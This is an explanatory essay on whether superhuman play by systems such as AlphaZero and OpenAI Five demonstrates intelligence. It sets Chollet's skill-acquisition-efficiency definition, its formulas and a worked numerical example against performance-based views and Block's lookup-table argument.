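# Skill or Learning Efficiency: What Superhuman Game Play Shows About Machine Intelligence

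## Superhuman game play and the two readings of it

Games have served as a test for computer programs since the first decade of computing. They have exact rules, indisputable results, and human experts to compare against. For much of that time, people regarded strong play at chess or Go as a mark of high intelligence. Programs now play both games better than any person and have beaten human champions or human reference scores in many video games.

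People draw different conclusions about machine intelligence from the same few results. On one reading, superhuman game play is intelligence in a limited domain. On the other, it is skill that developers produced with large amounts of computation and data, whereas intelligence is how efficiently a system learns something new.

### Four results

IBM's chess machine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in New York in 1997. It had two main parts, a design that *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) traces to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. A search function looks ahead through possible moves and replies, and an evaluation function scores the position at the end of each line. The program assumes that each side will choose its best reply, and works back from the scores to a move. People wrote the evaluation function. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning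 Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) explains that in programs of this kind, people pick features such as material, pawn structure and king safety, and the program adds these up according to their weights. The rest of Deep Blue's strength came from speed. *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) gives 200 million positions a second for Deep Blue and two for Kasparov.

The Atari results came from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. In 2015 the AI company DeepMind published DQN, a program that learned 49 Atari games from the screen image and the score, and reached human level or better on 29 of them. Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, then reported the first such agent to exceed the standard human score on all 57 games of the usual test set. Skiing was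 the last game on which it passed that score, partly because the game gives its reward only at the end of a run, so the agent has to work out which of many earlier actions slowed it down. "Superhuman" here means better than a reference player, and Badia and colleagues note that the human scores may understate what is possible.

Computers took much longer to master Go than chess. A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess. Go programs had been near strong amateur level for years before DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professionals, four games to one in March 2016. AlphaGo had started from records of human games. Its successor AlphaGo Zero used none and trained for 40 days, according to *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019). AlphaZero, which Silver and colleagues introduced in 2017, extended the method to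 chess and shogi (Japanese chess). It lost none of 100 games against Stockfish, then a leading chess program, and in a later match of 1,000 games it won 155 and lost 6.

OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Each team sees only part of the map, and a game takes around 20,000 decisions. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the system beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none on 13 April 2019. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, although 3,140 of those wins came when opponents quit early. The system played a reduced version of the game with 17 of the 117 characters, and hand-written scripts made some of its decisions, such as the order in which it bought items.

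### How AlphaZero chose one move

Silver and colleagues published ten of the games against Stockfish. In one, AlphaZero played White and on its sixth move pushed its queen's pawn to a square where Black could take it. White was a pawn down by the end of the eighth move. The push was a mistake if you count only material, but AlphaZero won on move 60.

Two components produced the move. One is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers, called weights, come from training. Its input is a stack of grids showing where each kind of piece is now and where it was over the last few moves. It outputs a probability for every legal move, which serves as a first guess at which moves are worth examining, and a value *v* between −1 and +1, which estimates how the game will end.

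The other component is a tree search, which tests the guess. Starting from the current position, the program simulates a line of play. At each step it favors moves that the network rates as likely, that have led to good values so far, and that it has seldom tried. When the line reaches a position new to the search, the network evaluates it, and the program averages that value into its record for every move along the line. It then starts another line from the current position. If lines that begin with the pawn push keep reaching high-value positions despite the missing pawn, the search returns to the push more and more often. In a match, the program plays the move it has visited most. At 80,000 positions a second, it searches close to five million in a minute. Stockfish, whose hand-written evaluation takes much less computation, searched 70 million a second.

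None of this would find a good sacrifice if the network's guesses were poor, and at the start they are random. AlphaZero improves them by self-play, that is, by playing both sides of its own practice games. During training it ran 800 simulations for each move and chose moves in proportion to their visits, so that the games varied. The rules then settle the result *z*: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win. Every position in the game becomes a training example, and the program changes its weights *θ* so as to reduce the quantity

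*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖*θ*‖²

Here **p** stands for the network's move probabilities and **π** for the share of visits that the search gave to each move. The squared difference grows with the error in the predicted result. The middle term grows when the network gives low probability to moves that the search visited often, and the last term penalizes large weights. The search improves on the network's move probabilities, the network is trained to match the improved ones, and the next search starts from the updated network. The only reward is the result of the game.

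AlphaZero's training ended before its match against Stockfish began. Its weights no longer changed, so losing one game would not have affected how it played the next. It discarded whatever its search found about the pawn push during those sixty seconds.

Chess is also a fixed game. The rules, board and scoring were the same in training and in the match, and the developers knew them beforehand and built them in. AlphaZero has exact code for the rules so that it can simulate lines of play, and its input and output grids follow the way chess pieces move. For shogi and Go, the developers ran the same algorithm again from random weights, with grids adapted to each game. This produced a separate network for each game, and the chess network cannot play Go.

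### How much practice the systems had

Deep Blue has no comparable practice figure because its knowledge of chess came largely from people. For the other systems, we can compare the amount of play used in training with the amount humans play, but only to about one significant digit.

| System | Practice | Rough human equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 200 million frames per game | 38 days of play without a break; the human tester had about two hours per game |
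| Agent57 | 5 billion frames to pass the human score in 51 games; 78 billion for Skiing | about 2.6 years of non-stop play per game; about 41 years for Skiing |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million games | about 12,000 years at ten games a day |
| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million games | about 420 professional careers of 50,000 games each |
| OpenAI Five | about 45,000 years of play | 20,000 to 33,000 times what one professional needs |

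The Dota figure for the system comes from OpenAI (2019). The human figure in that row is less well supported. OpenAI's Greg Brockman gave a range of 12,000 to 20,000 hours to become a professional in a 2018 press report, *Openai dota 2 bot ai five 5v5 matches*. Even if he was off by a factor of ten, the gap between the system and a human would still be enormous. OpenAI acknowledged that the team had expected to need sophisticated new algorithms but found that it mainly needed scale, and that this required an amount of experience that can be impractical outside a game or a simulation.

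The practice amounts in the table describe particular methods, and methods improve. In the game Alien, the agent in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) averaged about 41,000 points after 200 million frames, while Agent57 had about 3,100 after a billion. Agent57 did eventually reach about 253,000, after 90 billion frames. The large amount of practice needed in 2020 is therefore not evidence of a permanent limit.

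The other complication is that the speed of learning can be measured in time or in games played, and which to use is part of the dispute. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training and completed its 44 million games in nine hours, on some 5,000 specialised processors. It learned chess in less time than any person has, but hardly anyone has needed as many games.

### The two readings

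Nobody on either side denies that the programs play as well as the scores indicate. They part over what the play is evidence of.

The performance reading treats superhuman play as direct evidence of intelligence. To win at Go, a system has to choose well among more continuations than any computer could list, in positions it has never seen, against opponents who have devoted their lives to the game. We call people who can do this intelligent without further argument. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, defined the field in 1968 as the science of making machines perform tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. By that definition, each mastered game is a success. Chollet (2019) disagrees with this reading in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, but quotes the complaint of a writer named Reed: "If I beat the world's chess champion, I'd be regarded as highly bright." Refusing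 to call a machine intelligent just because we know how it works looks like changing the standard. The claim can also be modest. Plaat calls the subject of his book "one kind of intelligence", the kind that two-person games of tactics and strategy require, which leaves open whether the program could do anything else.

The efficiency reading starts from how people acquire such skill. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a grandmaster's play is good evidence of an ability to learn many other things. The inference fails for a machine whose developers could supply the skill by writing the knowledge in or generating unlimited practice games. Chollet, who was a researcher at Google when he made the fullest case for this reading, says that developers can "buy" skill this way. If so, a system's intelligence would show in how little knowledge and practice it needs to become good at something new, which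 beating a champion does not measure.

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. A match measures skill, which is how well a system performs at one given task. Under the efficiency reading, we should measure how much skill a system gains at new tasks for a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. A system can be very high on one measure and low on the other. We can learn a good deal about AlphaZero's skill at chess from its pawn push, but almost nothing about how well it would play with a tenth of the practice.

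The match with Stockfish gave each program one minute per move, which is how chess players usually understand fairness, but it did not equalise hardware or practice. That is appropriate for finding out which program plays better, just as a tournament does not handicap players who studied harder. A comparison of learners, however, has to account for both hardware and practice, and a comparison with people also has to account for everything the human player knew before the game.

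The two sides may also be judging different things. The frozen chess network, which chose the pawn push, can only play chess. The training algorithm is more general, since it produced strong players of three games with nearly the same settings, but it does not itself choose moves. Both depend on the people who devised the algorithm. The contributions of people and machine are fairly easy to separate for Deep Blue, because people did most of the learning about chess before the machine was switched on. They are much harder to separate for OpenAI Five. Berner and colleagues trained one system for ten months and modified the network more than twenty times in that time, to enlarge it or fit it to new versions of the game, each time continuing the training from where it had stopped. The score against OG does not show how much of the resulting skill came from the learner and how much from its engineers.

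## The argument that skill alone does not show intelligence

Dividing the credit between a learner and its engineers is a problem for every game-playing system, not just OpenAI Five. Chollet uses this problem to build a general argument about what a score in a known game can be evidence of. The argument has the following steps.

1. A system's skill at a task depends on its priors (whatever it has before practice that is relevant to the task) and on its experience (the relevant information it receives while practising).
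2. If developers know the task beforehand, they can supply as much of either as they can afford.
3. Extra priors or experience can raise the score without improving the system's ability to generalize, that is, to handle situations that differ from those it has met before.
4. A very high score is therefore compatible with almost no ability to generalize.
5. Intelligence lies in that ability, so the score does not measure intelligence.

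Developers can supply priors by working out the general solution to a kind of puzzle and writing it as code. A clear example is ANALOGY, a program that a researcher named Evans wrote in the 1960s to solve geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. Nobody expects the code to solve a different kind of puzzle, although the developer probably could. Chollet says that such a program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper that carry the proof of a theorem.

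Chollet accepts that a machine that learns may be intelligent, but he argues that training on data does not guarantee it, because more data about one task can improve skill at that task and nothing else. Self-play makes such data almost unlimited. AlphaZero's practice games required processors and electricity, but no human opponents.

The last step is closer to a definition than a finding. Chollet himself makes it conditional, saying that no single skill demonstrates intelligence *if* intelligence lies in the process of acquiring skills. Someone who holds the performance reading can accept the earlier steps and reject this definition, but must still concede that a championship score is little evidence of how a system would handle a task its developers had not planned for. For many purposes this does not matter, and Chollet does not object to judging a chess program by its results if a chess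 program is all that anyone wants.

### Tables of stored answers

Chollet uses the example of a program that is little more than a lookup table to argue that a system can be skilled without being able to generalize. Its developers record a huge number of game situations and store a suitable action with each. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar one in the table and takes the action stored with it.

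A program could use a table of situations and actions to play a game in which a paddle has to meet a bouncing ball. For a ball falling at height 40, the table lists the action "move down". It has no entry for height 41, so the program uses the one for 40, and the paddle moves the right way. This is a very small amount of generalization. With ten million more entries, the gaps between stored situations would be smaller and the paddle would miss less often, but the program would still use the same rule to bridge them. Chollet claims that a program of this kind could "solve" any task for which developers can generate unlimited data, including any video game.

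He also thought, in 2019, that neural networks were similar in kind to such a table. He held that they could reach any level of skill, but only where their training examples densely covered the possible situations. Part of his evidence was that 30 million recorded driving situations had not been enough for a network to learn to drive from examples alone. This claim is separate from the thought experiment, which shows only that a high score without much generalization is conceivable. Whether AlphaZero is like the table depends on facts about AlphaZero.

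Ned Block imagined a similar machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). It is a program for the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. People could type only a finite number of conversations in an hour, and Block supposes that a large team of programmers writes down all those in which one side's replies make sense. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After each further message from the judge, it does the same with the whole conversation so far. The machine would respond sensibly to anything the judge typed, yet Block says that it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that the intelligence in its replies is that of the programmers.

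Block's imagined machine has a sensible reply to every possible input, so no question asked within the hour would expose it. He concludes that behavior is never sufficient for intelligence, and that it also matters how a system produces its behavior. Chollet's imagined table, by contrast, would fail once someone changed the task enough, so a better test could expose it. He wants AI researchers to test systems on tasks that neither the systems nor their developers have seen. If Block is right, passing even those tests would not guarantee intelligence, because a large enough team could in principle have stored answers to the new tasks too.

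Block says that if people build a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems, its intelligence is its own, just as ours is our own even though our parents did a great deal to produce it. By contrast, his conversation machine displays only its designers' intelligence, because a programmer thought of every clever reply in it. Nobody thought of AlphaZero's pawn push and stored it for the match, so Block's conclusion about his own machine does not apply to AlphaZero. To reach a similar conclusion about AlphaZero, one has to argue, as Chollet does, that unlimited practice can replace intelligence much as stored answers can.

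### What chess skill shows about a person

People who work on AI have long complained that critics change the standard for intelligence once a machine meets it, a pattern known as the AI effect. The writer Pamela McCorduck described how, each time somebody got a computer to play good checkers or solve simple problems, critics replied "that's not thinking". The history of chess gives the complaint some support. In 1973 Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, wrote that chess involves perception, memory, planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning, and many researchers assumed that a program would need all of these to play well. After Deep Blue won with fast search and hand-written evaluation, many people stopped regarding chess as a test of intelligence.

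Chollet answers that the original test relied on inferring a general ability to learn from good chess, which is valid only for people. Newell was right about the abilities humans need to play chess well, but a program can play well without using any of them. In that case, the intelligence was in the researchers' work of creating the program. Chollet thinks the AI effect complaint confuses this process with its product, an easy mistake because the two occur together in people.

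I would expect a defender of the performance reading to reply that critics can always find a reason to dismiss the latest success.

This is a fair reply to critics who never say what would satisfy them, but Chollet says he would be satisfied by high skill across a broad range of tasks that were new to both the system and its developers.

Even with people, whether good chess shows intelligence depends on where the moves come from. Block imagines a man named Jones who plays two grandmasters at once, with Black against one and White against the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves into the other game, so the two are playing each other. Jones is certain to win one game and lose the other, or draw both, but his play is no evidence of his intelligence, since he read about the trick in a comic book.

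Psychologists have measured how closely chess skill tracks general ability among players who choose their own moves. *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) combined 19 studies with 1,779 participants and found an average correlation of 0.24, which means that about 6% of the variation in one goes along with variation in the other. In a correction under the same title, Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues (2018) lowered the average to 0.22 because they had misapplied a formula for handling several measurements from the same people. At 0.22, a player one standard deviation better at chess than the average player would on average score only about three points higher on an IQ-type scale.

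The relationship also seems to weaken as players improve. In the 2016 analysis, fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, correlated with chess skill at 0.32 among unranked players and 0.14 among ranked ones. In samples with an average rating of 2000 or more, roughly expert level, the estimate was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Burgoyne and colleagues advise caution because ranked players differ less from one another in skill, which by itself lowers a correlation, and because most of the unranked players were young people whose skill was measured with a chess test instead of a rating.

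These results are consistent with Chollet's premise, which requires only that people who play chess well used a general ability to learn it. Weak players have such an ability too. The results count against the stronger idea, in the remark he quotes from Reed, that beating the world champion would show that a person is "highly bright". Chess players score about half a standard deviation above non-players on tests of cognitive ability, according to Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, but among serious players a higher rating is weak evidence of higher ability. Burgoyne and colleagues note that practice leaves the larger part of the difference in skill unexplained, but it does explain part of it, so people also gain some of their skill through experience.

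If the general ability lies in the learning and not in the learned skill, chess should be of little use for anything else, even to people. Researchers have tested for far transfer, meaning improvement in loosely related areas, by teaching chess to children and then measuring their mathematics, literacy and cognitive skills. Sala and Gobet found an average benefit of 0.34 standard deviations, but most of the studies compared the chess pupils with children who had no new activity, so the benefit could have come from the novelty of the lessons and the expectation of improving. The only study that gave the comparison group another activity found a benefit of 0.10 standard deviations.

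Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, estimate the effect of chess at 0.01 after correcting for unpublished results and keeping only comparisons with an active control group. That estimate is based on only three samples, but it is more credible because the estimates for music lessons, video games and memory training, which together had many more samples, were also almost exactly zero. The chess experiments involved children, so they don't show what decades of play do to an adult.

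The lack of transfer has a plausible explanation. Expert players rely heavily on tens of thousands of "chunks", meaningful configurations of pieces that they have learned to recognise, and Sala and Gobet argue that this knowledge is too specific to help elsewhere. A grandmaster's chess knowledge is therefore about as narrow as that of AlphaZero's frozen network. Unlike the network, however, the grandmaster can still use the ability to learn that produced this knowledge to learn something else.

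### Too many positions to store

The lookup table is a poor model of AlphaZero because chess and Go have far too many positions to store. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so there are about 64 billion possible sequences of seven moves, counting both sides. AlphaZero trained on 44 million games, which contain fewer than nine billion positions even at 200 positions per game. Many sequences lead to the same position, and most include moves that no good player would make, but a game can last more than a hundred moves, and each one multiplies the possibilities. AlphaZero must often have reached positions in its matches that it had not seen in training, and it played them better than Stockfish did.

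Using the most similar stored position is not enough either. Moving one pawn by one square can turn a won position into a lost one, so positions that look almost identical may need opposite treatment. A simple measure of similarity is enough for the paddle game, but a chess table would work only if its measure captured what matters in chess, and a measure that good would already contain most of the skill. Chollet acknowledges that the table's ability to generalize depends entirely on the similarity measure.

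Block considers the same objection to his conversation machine. By a rough estimate, an hour of conversation allows 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings of sentences, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what the word "intelligence" means. If giving sensible answers were all there is to intelligence, even an imaginary machine that gave them would count as intelligent.

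That reply does not help Chollet, whose claim is about what actual scores are evidence of. If nobody could build a table that plays superhuman chess, then a program that plays superhuman chess is not such a table, and its results are evidence of some other way of choosing moves. Block discusses a similar proposal, that an intelligent system must give sensible answers without an exponential explosion of search. It is based on a remark by Newell and Herbert Simon that the task of intelligence is to avert this explosion. Block objects that the proposal already concedes his main point, since it makes intelligence depend on the internal process. Someone who thinks that AlphaZero is intelligent at chess can accept this, because AlphaZero's network is what allows it to look at relatively few positions.

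Researchers have also looked inside the network. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) uses probing, which tests whether human chess concepts can be predicted from the network's internal activity. After training, many could be predicted accurately, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game and nothing in its training rewarded playing like a person. Its knowledge of openings developed rapidly at around the time many of these concepts became predictable. There would be no reason to expect these results if AlphaZero had only memorized positions. However, a concept may be predictable from the network's activity without influencing its moves.

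A later paper, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), looked for concepts that people do not already have. It reports that AlphaZero's games contain features absent from human games, and describes a way to extract new chess concepts from the network. Four of the world's top grandmasters then studied example positions to test whether people could understand and apply these concepts. If a grandmaster can learn an idea from some positions and use it in others, the idea is a generalization about chess.

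AlphaZero can therefore generalize, but Chollet would reply that it does so within a known task. He distinguishes several degrees of generalization. A program that plays tic-tac-toe by working through every possibility does not generalize, because it never meets a position it has not accounted for. Local generalization means handling new cases of a familiar kind, as when a network trained on photographs of cats and dogs sorts photographs it has not seen. Broad generalization would let a robot make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, coping with situations its developers had not foreseen. Extreme generalization, which he attributed in 2019 only to humans and possibly other animals, extends to entirely new kinds of task.

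On this scale AlphaZero's play is local generalization. The positions in a match are new to the network, but they belong to a game that it had practised millions of times and whose rules its developers knew and built in. Chollet also separates what is new to the system from what is new to its developers. A chess position can be new to the system, but the game of chess is not new to the system or its developers.

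The reply supports a narrower version of the argument. Superhuman play at chess or Go shows generalization, because no system could reach that level by storing positions, but it does not show that the system could learn a different task, or how much practice it would need. Local generalization ranges from telling cats from dogs to finding a sound pawn sacrifice that most strong players would reject. Someone who calls AlphaZero intelligent in a limited domain may mean only that it is exceptionally good at this kind of generalization, and Chollet's argument gives them no reason to stop using the word that way.

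### OpenAI Five

Chollet's own example of skill gained through extensive practice is OpenAI Five, which had 45,000 years of it. Yet within days of its release to the public, players who were not champions found strategies that beat it reliably. He adds that it never learned the full game, only a version with fewer characters.

The restricted set of characters is good evidence for part of his case. A person who has mastered Dota 2 with 17 characters would have to learn the others, but usually without the equivalent of another large training run. The restriction also shows how developers can adapt a task to suit their system.

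The public defeats are harder to interpret. OpenAI Five lost only 40 to 50 of its more than 7,000 public games, and it won about 99% even when wins in which opponents quit early are excluded. A few teams may still have found a weakness and used it repeatedly while almost everyone else lost. The system's skill, measured by average performance, was extremely high, but a high average does not rule out a weakness that few opponents know how to exploit.

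One would expect such a weakness if practice had covered some situations thoroughly and others hardly at all. In self-play, a system mostly meets strategies that its own copies try, and human players may try others. But people, including professionals who have played for years, also lose to strategies they have not seen before. To count the defeats as a failure of generalization, one would need to know how different the winning strategies were from anything in the 45,000 years of practice. Losing to slightly different strategies would be a serious failure, but a human team might also have lost to very different ones. Chollet's formal definition of intelligence includes a term for this difference, but the win rate and the defeats do not show how large it was.

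## Skill-acquisition efficiency: the formal definition and a worked example

We need a unit of difference to judge whether the strategies that beat OpenAI Five were slight variations on its practice games or something quite new. Chollet uses bits of computer code. He treats a way of playing as a program and takes the shortest program that plays well enough. Then he asks how much of that program the learner had at the start, how much practice supplied, and how much was still missing after both. By his definition, a system is intelligent to the extent that, averaged over a range of tasks, it reaches high skill with little prior knowledge and practice, even when a large part of the program is missing.

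### The learner and the program it produces

In Chollet's set-up, a task presents situations, accepts a response to each, and returns a score and feedback. An "intelligent system" does the learning and writes a "skill program", and only the program responds to the situations.

In each round of training, the task presents a situation, the system outputs its current skill program, the program responds, the task returns a score and feedback, and the system updates its internal state. The whole series of situations, responses and feedback is called the curriculum. At the end of training, the system outputs a final skill program, which is then evaluated on a new series of situations. The program can store information as it runs, but the system can no longer revise it. Skill is the program's score in this evaluation.

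AlphaZero's training algorithm is the intelligent system, and its frozen network and tree search together form the skill program. Deep Blue is also a skill program, but the system that produced it consisted mostly of IBM's engineers. Because skill is a property of the program and intelligence is a property of the system that produced it, one should examine the program to assess skill and the system to assess intelligence. The distinction is less clear in people, because a grandmaster uses the same brain to learn and to play, and keeps learning during the game.

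One also has to decide when the learning starts. For AlphaZero, the natural choice is just before the first practice game, when the weights are random. If the starting point were after training, everything in the network would count as prior knowledge. *PotARCin* (2026), which tests language models on puzzles where a solver infers a rule from a few examples, puts the starting point after training. It treats the examples as the experience and the rule as the skill, so whatever the model learned from its training text counts as prior knowledge, no matter how much that is.

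### Program length as a measure of information

Algorithmic complexity, also called Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of symbols. Chollet writes it *H*(*s*) for a string *s* and counts the length in bits. A string of a million ones has low complexity because the short program "print 1 a million times" produces it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, since no program can do much better than storing the whole record.

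*H*(*s* | *r*) is the length of the shortest program that produces *s* when given a string *r* as input. If *r* already contains *s*, the program only has to copy it, and the length is close to zero. If *r* is no help, the length is about *H*(*s*). The difference between *H*(*s*) and *H*(*s* | *r*) is the amount of information that *r* holds about *s*.

Skill programs are strings too, and so are the code and memory of a learning system. We can therefore use the same measure to calculate how much information a learner contains about a good way to play.

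### The formulas

The definition uses a required skill level, *θ*, for each task. Sol is the shortest skill program that reaches at least *θ* in the evaluation. TrainSol is the shortest skill program that performs as well as possible on the training situations. IS₀ is the learning system before training, and ISₜ is the system at step *t* of training.

Sol and TrainSol can differ a great deal. Suppose the ball in the paddle game moves slowly in training. A program that always moves the paddle toward the ball's current height then never misses. In the evaluation the ball is fast, so the paddle has to start moving early toward the place where the ball will arrive. Sol must therefore include a calculation of that place, which TrainSol doesn't need.

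A software developer's blog post, *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* (2022), suggests why the shortest program that fits the training examples might not also be the best guess about new ones. With only a few examples, a "cheater" program that hard-codes part of the output may be shorter than one that expresses the real rule.

Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that is still missing when one has both the best simple training solution and the initial system:

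*GD* = *H*(Sol | TrainSol, IS₀) / *H*(Sol)

It is 0 if nothing is missing and about 1 if neither is any help.

Priors are the share of the solution that the system holds before training:

*P* = [*H*(Sol) − *H*(Sol | IS₀)] / *H*(Sol)

Experience adds up, over all the steps of training, the information about the solution that the new data contain and the system does not yet have:

*E* = Σₜ [*H*(Sol | ISₜ) − *H*(Sol | ISₜ, dataₜ)] / *H*(Sol)

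Here dataₜ stands for the situation, response and feedback at step *t*. Information adds to *E* only if it is relevant to the solution and the system has not already absorbed it.

The intelligence of the system is then

*I* = average over tasks of { *ω* · *θ* · Σ Pr(*C*) · *GD* / (*P* + *E*) }

The average runs over a chosen set of tasks, which Chollet calls the scope. The weight *ω* expresses how much skill at each task is worth, which makes points in different games comparable. The sum runs over the curricula *C* that bring the system up to the required skill *θ*, and Pr(*C*) is the probability of each. In a second version of the formula, the required skill is the highest that the system can reach on the task.

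Without the weights and probabilities, each task contributes its skill times *GD* / (*P* + *E*).

### Two learners with the same skill

Suppose the shortest good solution to a game is 1,000 bits long. The initial system supplies 200 of these bits, so *P* = 0.2. Training supplies another 500, and the remaining 300 are in neither the initial system nor the simplest training solution, so *GD* = 0.3.

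A fast learner absorbs everything the first time it appears. It receives 500 relevant bits, so *E* = 0.5, and its ratio is 0.3 / (0.2 + 0.5), or about 0.43.

A slow learner has to see the same 500 bits four times. It lacks all 500 at the first showing and retains 100 of them, so it lacks 400 at the second, 300 at the third and 100 at the fourth, after which it has them all. The formula adds up the bits the system lacks at each showing, which gives 500 + 400 + 300 + 100 = 1,300 bits, so *E* = 1.3. The ratio is 0.3 / (0.2 + 1.3) = 0.20.

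If both final programs reach the required skill *θ*, a match between them could well end in a draw. Their scores in the game would not show that one learner is more than twice as efficient as the other.

| Case | *P* | *E* | *GD* | *GD* / (*P* + *E*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.43 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.20 |
| System that starts with the solution | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
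| Fast learner, training solution suffices | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

The program in the third row, whose developers worked out the game and wrote down the answer, plays perfectly without practice and scores zero. Writing in only part of the answer also lowers the score if training would not have supplied that part. If developers gave the fast learner half of the 300 missing bits, *P* would rise to 0.35, *GD* would fall to 0.15, and the ratio would drop from 0.43 to about 0.18. If they wrote in some of the 500 bits that training would have supplied, *P* would rise by as much as *E* fell, and the ratio would stay the same.

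In the last row the learner gets no credit because the task requires no generalization. The simplest program that does well in training also does well in the evaluation, so a learner can succeed by finding it. Chollet intends this result, since in his view intelligence must involve handling situations that the training left uncertain. But it is awkward for fixed games, because the definition counts sample efficiency only when the evaluation requires generalization. If the evaluation only repeated what they had practised, an agent that masters an Atari game in two hours, another that needs 38 days, and a person would all score zero.

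### Tests that are new to the developers

Chollet distinguishes system-centric generalization, which is success in situations new to the system, from developer-aware generalization, which is success in situations new to both the system and its developers. Only developer-aware generalization counts toward intelligence in his formula, because *GD* takes IS₀ into account.

Including IS₀ in the formula keeps the developers' knowledge from being counted as the system's own generalization. Without it, difficulty would depend only on how much of the solution the simplest training program lacks. In the example above, if the 200 bits in the initial system don't overlap with the 500 from training, the program lacks 500 of the 1,000 bits, so the difficulty would be 0.5. The system that starts with the complete solution would then score 0.5 / 1 = 0.5, and the slow learner would score 0.5 / 1.5, about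 0.33, so a program that learned nothing would outscore one that learned.

IS₀ includes only what the developers put in before training. For OpenAI Five, a full account would also have to include what its engineers added by changing the network during training.

Nobody can measure how many bits of a solution a large system contains, so in practice testers have to control what the developers know. They can keep the test secret and make it unlike anything the developers could have prepared for. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) takes this approach with a set of new puzzle games. Its official scores cover only systems that nobody has specially prepared for the games, and the foundation describes these scores as a measure of developer-aware generalization.

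Chollet also calls local generalization "robustness", broad generalization "flexibility" and extreme generalization "generality". The definition can apply to any of these, depending on the scope. With a scope of chess openings, it would measure something close to robustness, and measuring generality requires a very wide scope.

### What the formulas imply for self-play

Chollet's general argument suggests that AlphaZero would score low at chess, because its extensive practice left little to generalize to and made the denominator very large. The formulas also give a score close to zero, but for a different reason.

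Algorithmic complexity measures a program's length, not its running time. In principle, a very short program can play perfect chess by searching every possible continuation to the end of the game. It needs only the rules and a few lines of instructions, though it would not finish choosing its first move in the lifetime of the universe. If the task sets no time limit, the shortest solution is no longer than this program. AlphaZero's initial code already contained the rules, and therefore nearly all of the solution, so *P* is close to 1 and *GD* is close to 0.

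Under this definition, AlphaZero's 44 million games of self-play add almost nothing to its experience, *E*. AlphaZero produced the games from its own code and weights, and worked out the results with rules it already had. Someone with unlimited computing power could have derived every game from the state of the system beforehand, apart from the random choices, which hold no information about good chess.

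A time limit on each move would rule out exhaustive search as a skill program, but it would not change the result much, because the formulas also put no limit on the computation that leads from the initial system to the solution. A short instruction to run AlphaZero's training is enough to produce a strong player.

A beginner who has just read the rules of chess would get the same values as AlphaZero, because the beginner also has the whole solution in this sense. So the formulas, taken literally, cannot support the criticism that AlphaZero needed far more practice than a person. They work more as intended for Atari, where the agent does not have the game's code and has to learn from the screen what its actions do. The frames give the agent information it did not already have, and a slow learner may need the same information many times.

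Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) use AlphaZero in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* to illustrate this problem with information theory in general. The rules of chess and the training algorithm are both simple to describe, yet the trained network plays at a superhuman level and takes megabytes to store. Algorithmic information theory implies that the network has learned almost nothing, because a fixed procedure cannot add more information to its input than the procedure itself contains. Finzi and colleagues reject that conclusion and attribute it to the assumption of unlimited computation.

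Epiplexity is a proposed alternative to algorithmic complexity that measures how much structure an observer with limited computation can learn from data. It is the length of the program that gives the shortest total description of the data, among programs that run within a time limit. The total description includes both the program and whatever the program fails to predict.

Researchers trained language models to predict the state of a row of 64 cells, each either on or off, after 48 steps of a simple rule. With one rule, the models quickly learned to predict it perfectly and needed to learn very little. With another, they made no progress, and the results might as well have been random. With a third, they kept improving and learned a lot of structure. The rules are all equally short, so the structure the models learned in the third case came from carrying out the computation. Self-play could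 similarly create information about chess that a system would then have to learn.

If Chollet's formula limited computation, it could count practice games as experience, as he seems to intend. He left computation out on purpose, and lists efficiency in computation, time, energy and risk as possible additions for particular uses. Leaving out most of these only narrows the definition, but leaving out computation also changes what "experience" and "priors" mean.

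The same assumption leaves 300 bits unexplained in the worked example, where the fast learner starts with 200 of the solution's 1,000 bits and receives 500 more. A learner that follows a fixed procedure cannot compute the missing bits from what it has, at least not in the sense that *H* measures. If such a learner ended up with the shortest solution itself, its *P* + *E* would be about 1 or more, because all 1,000 bits must have come from its initial state or its data. The fast learner's total is 0.7, so it must have been lucky or found a different program that plays equally well. Much of what we ordinarily call inference is getting more out of the same data by working on them for longer, and the formulas do not account for that work separately.

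### What one has to choose, and what nobody can compute

No general procedure can compute *H*. Proving that a program is the shortest would require ruling out every shorter one, and some of those run for a very long time with no sign of whether they will ever stop. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, adds that no computable function can stay within a fixed distance of *H* for all strings. Finding a shorter program lowers the estimate, but one cannot tell how far it still is from *H*.

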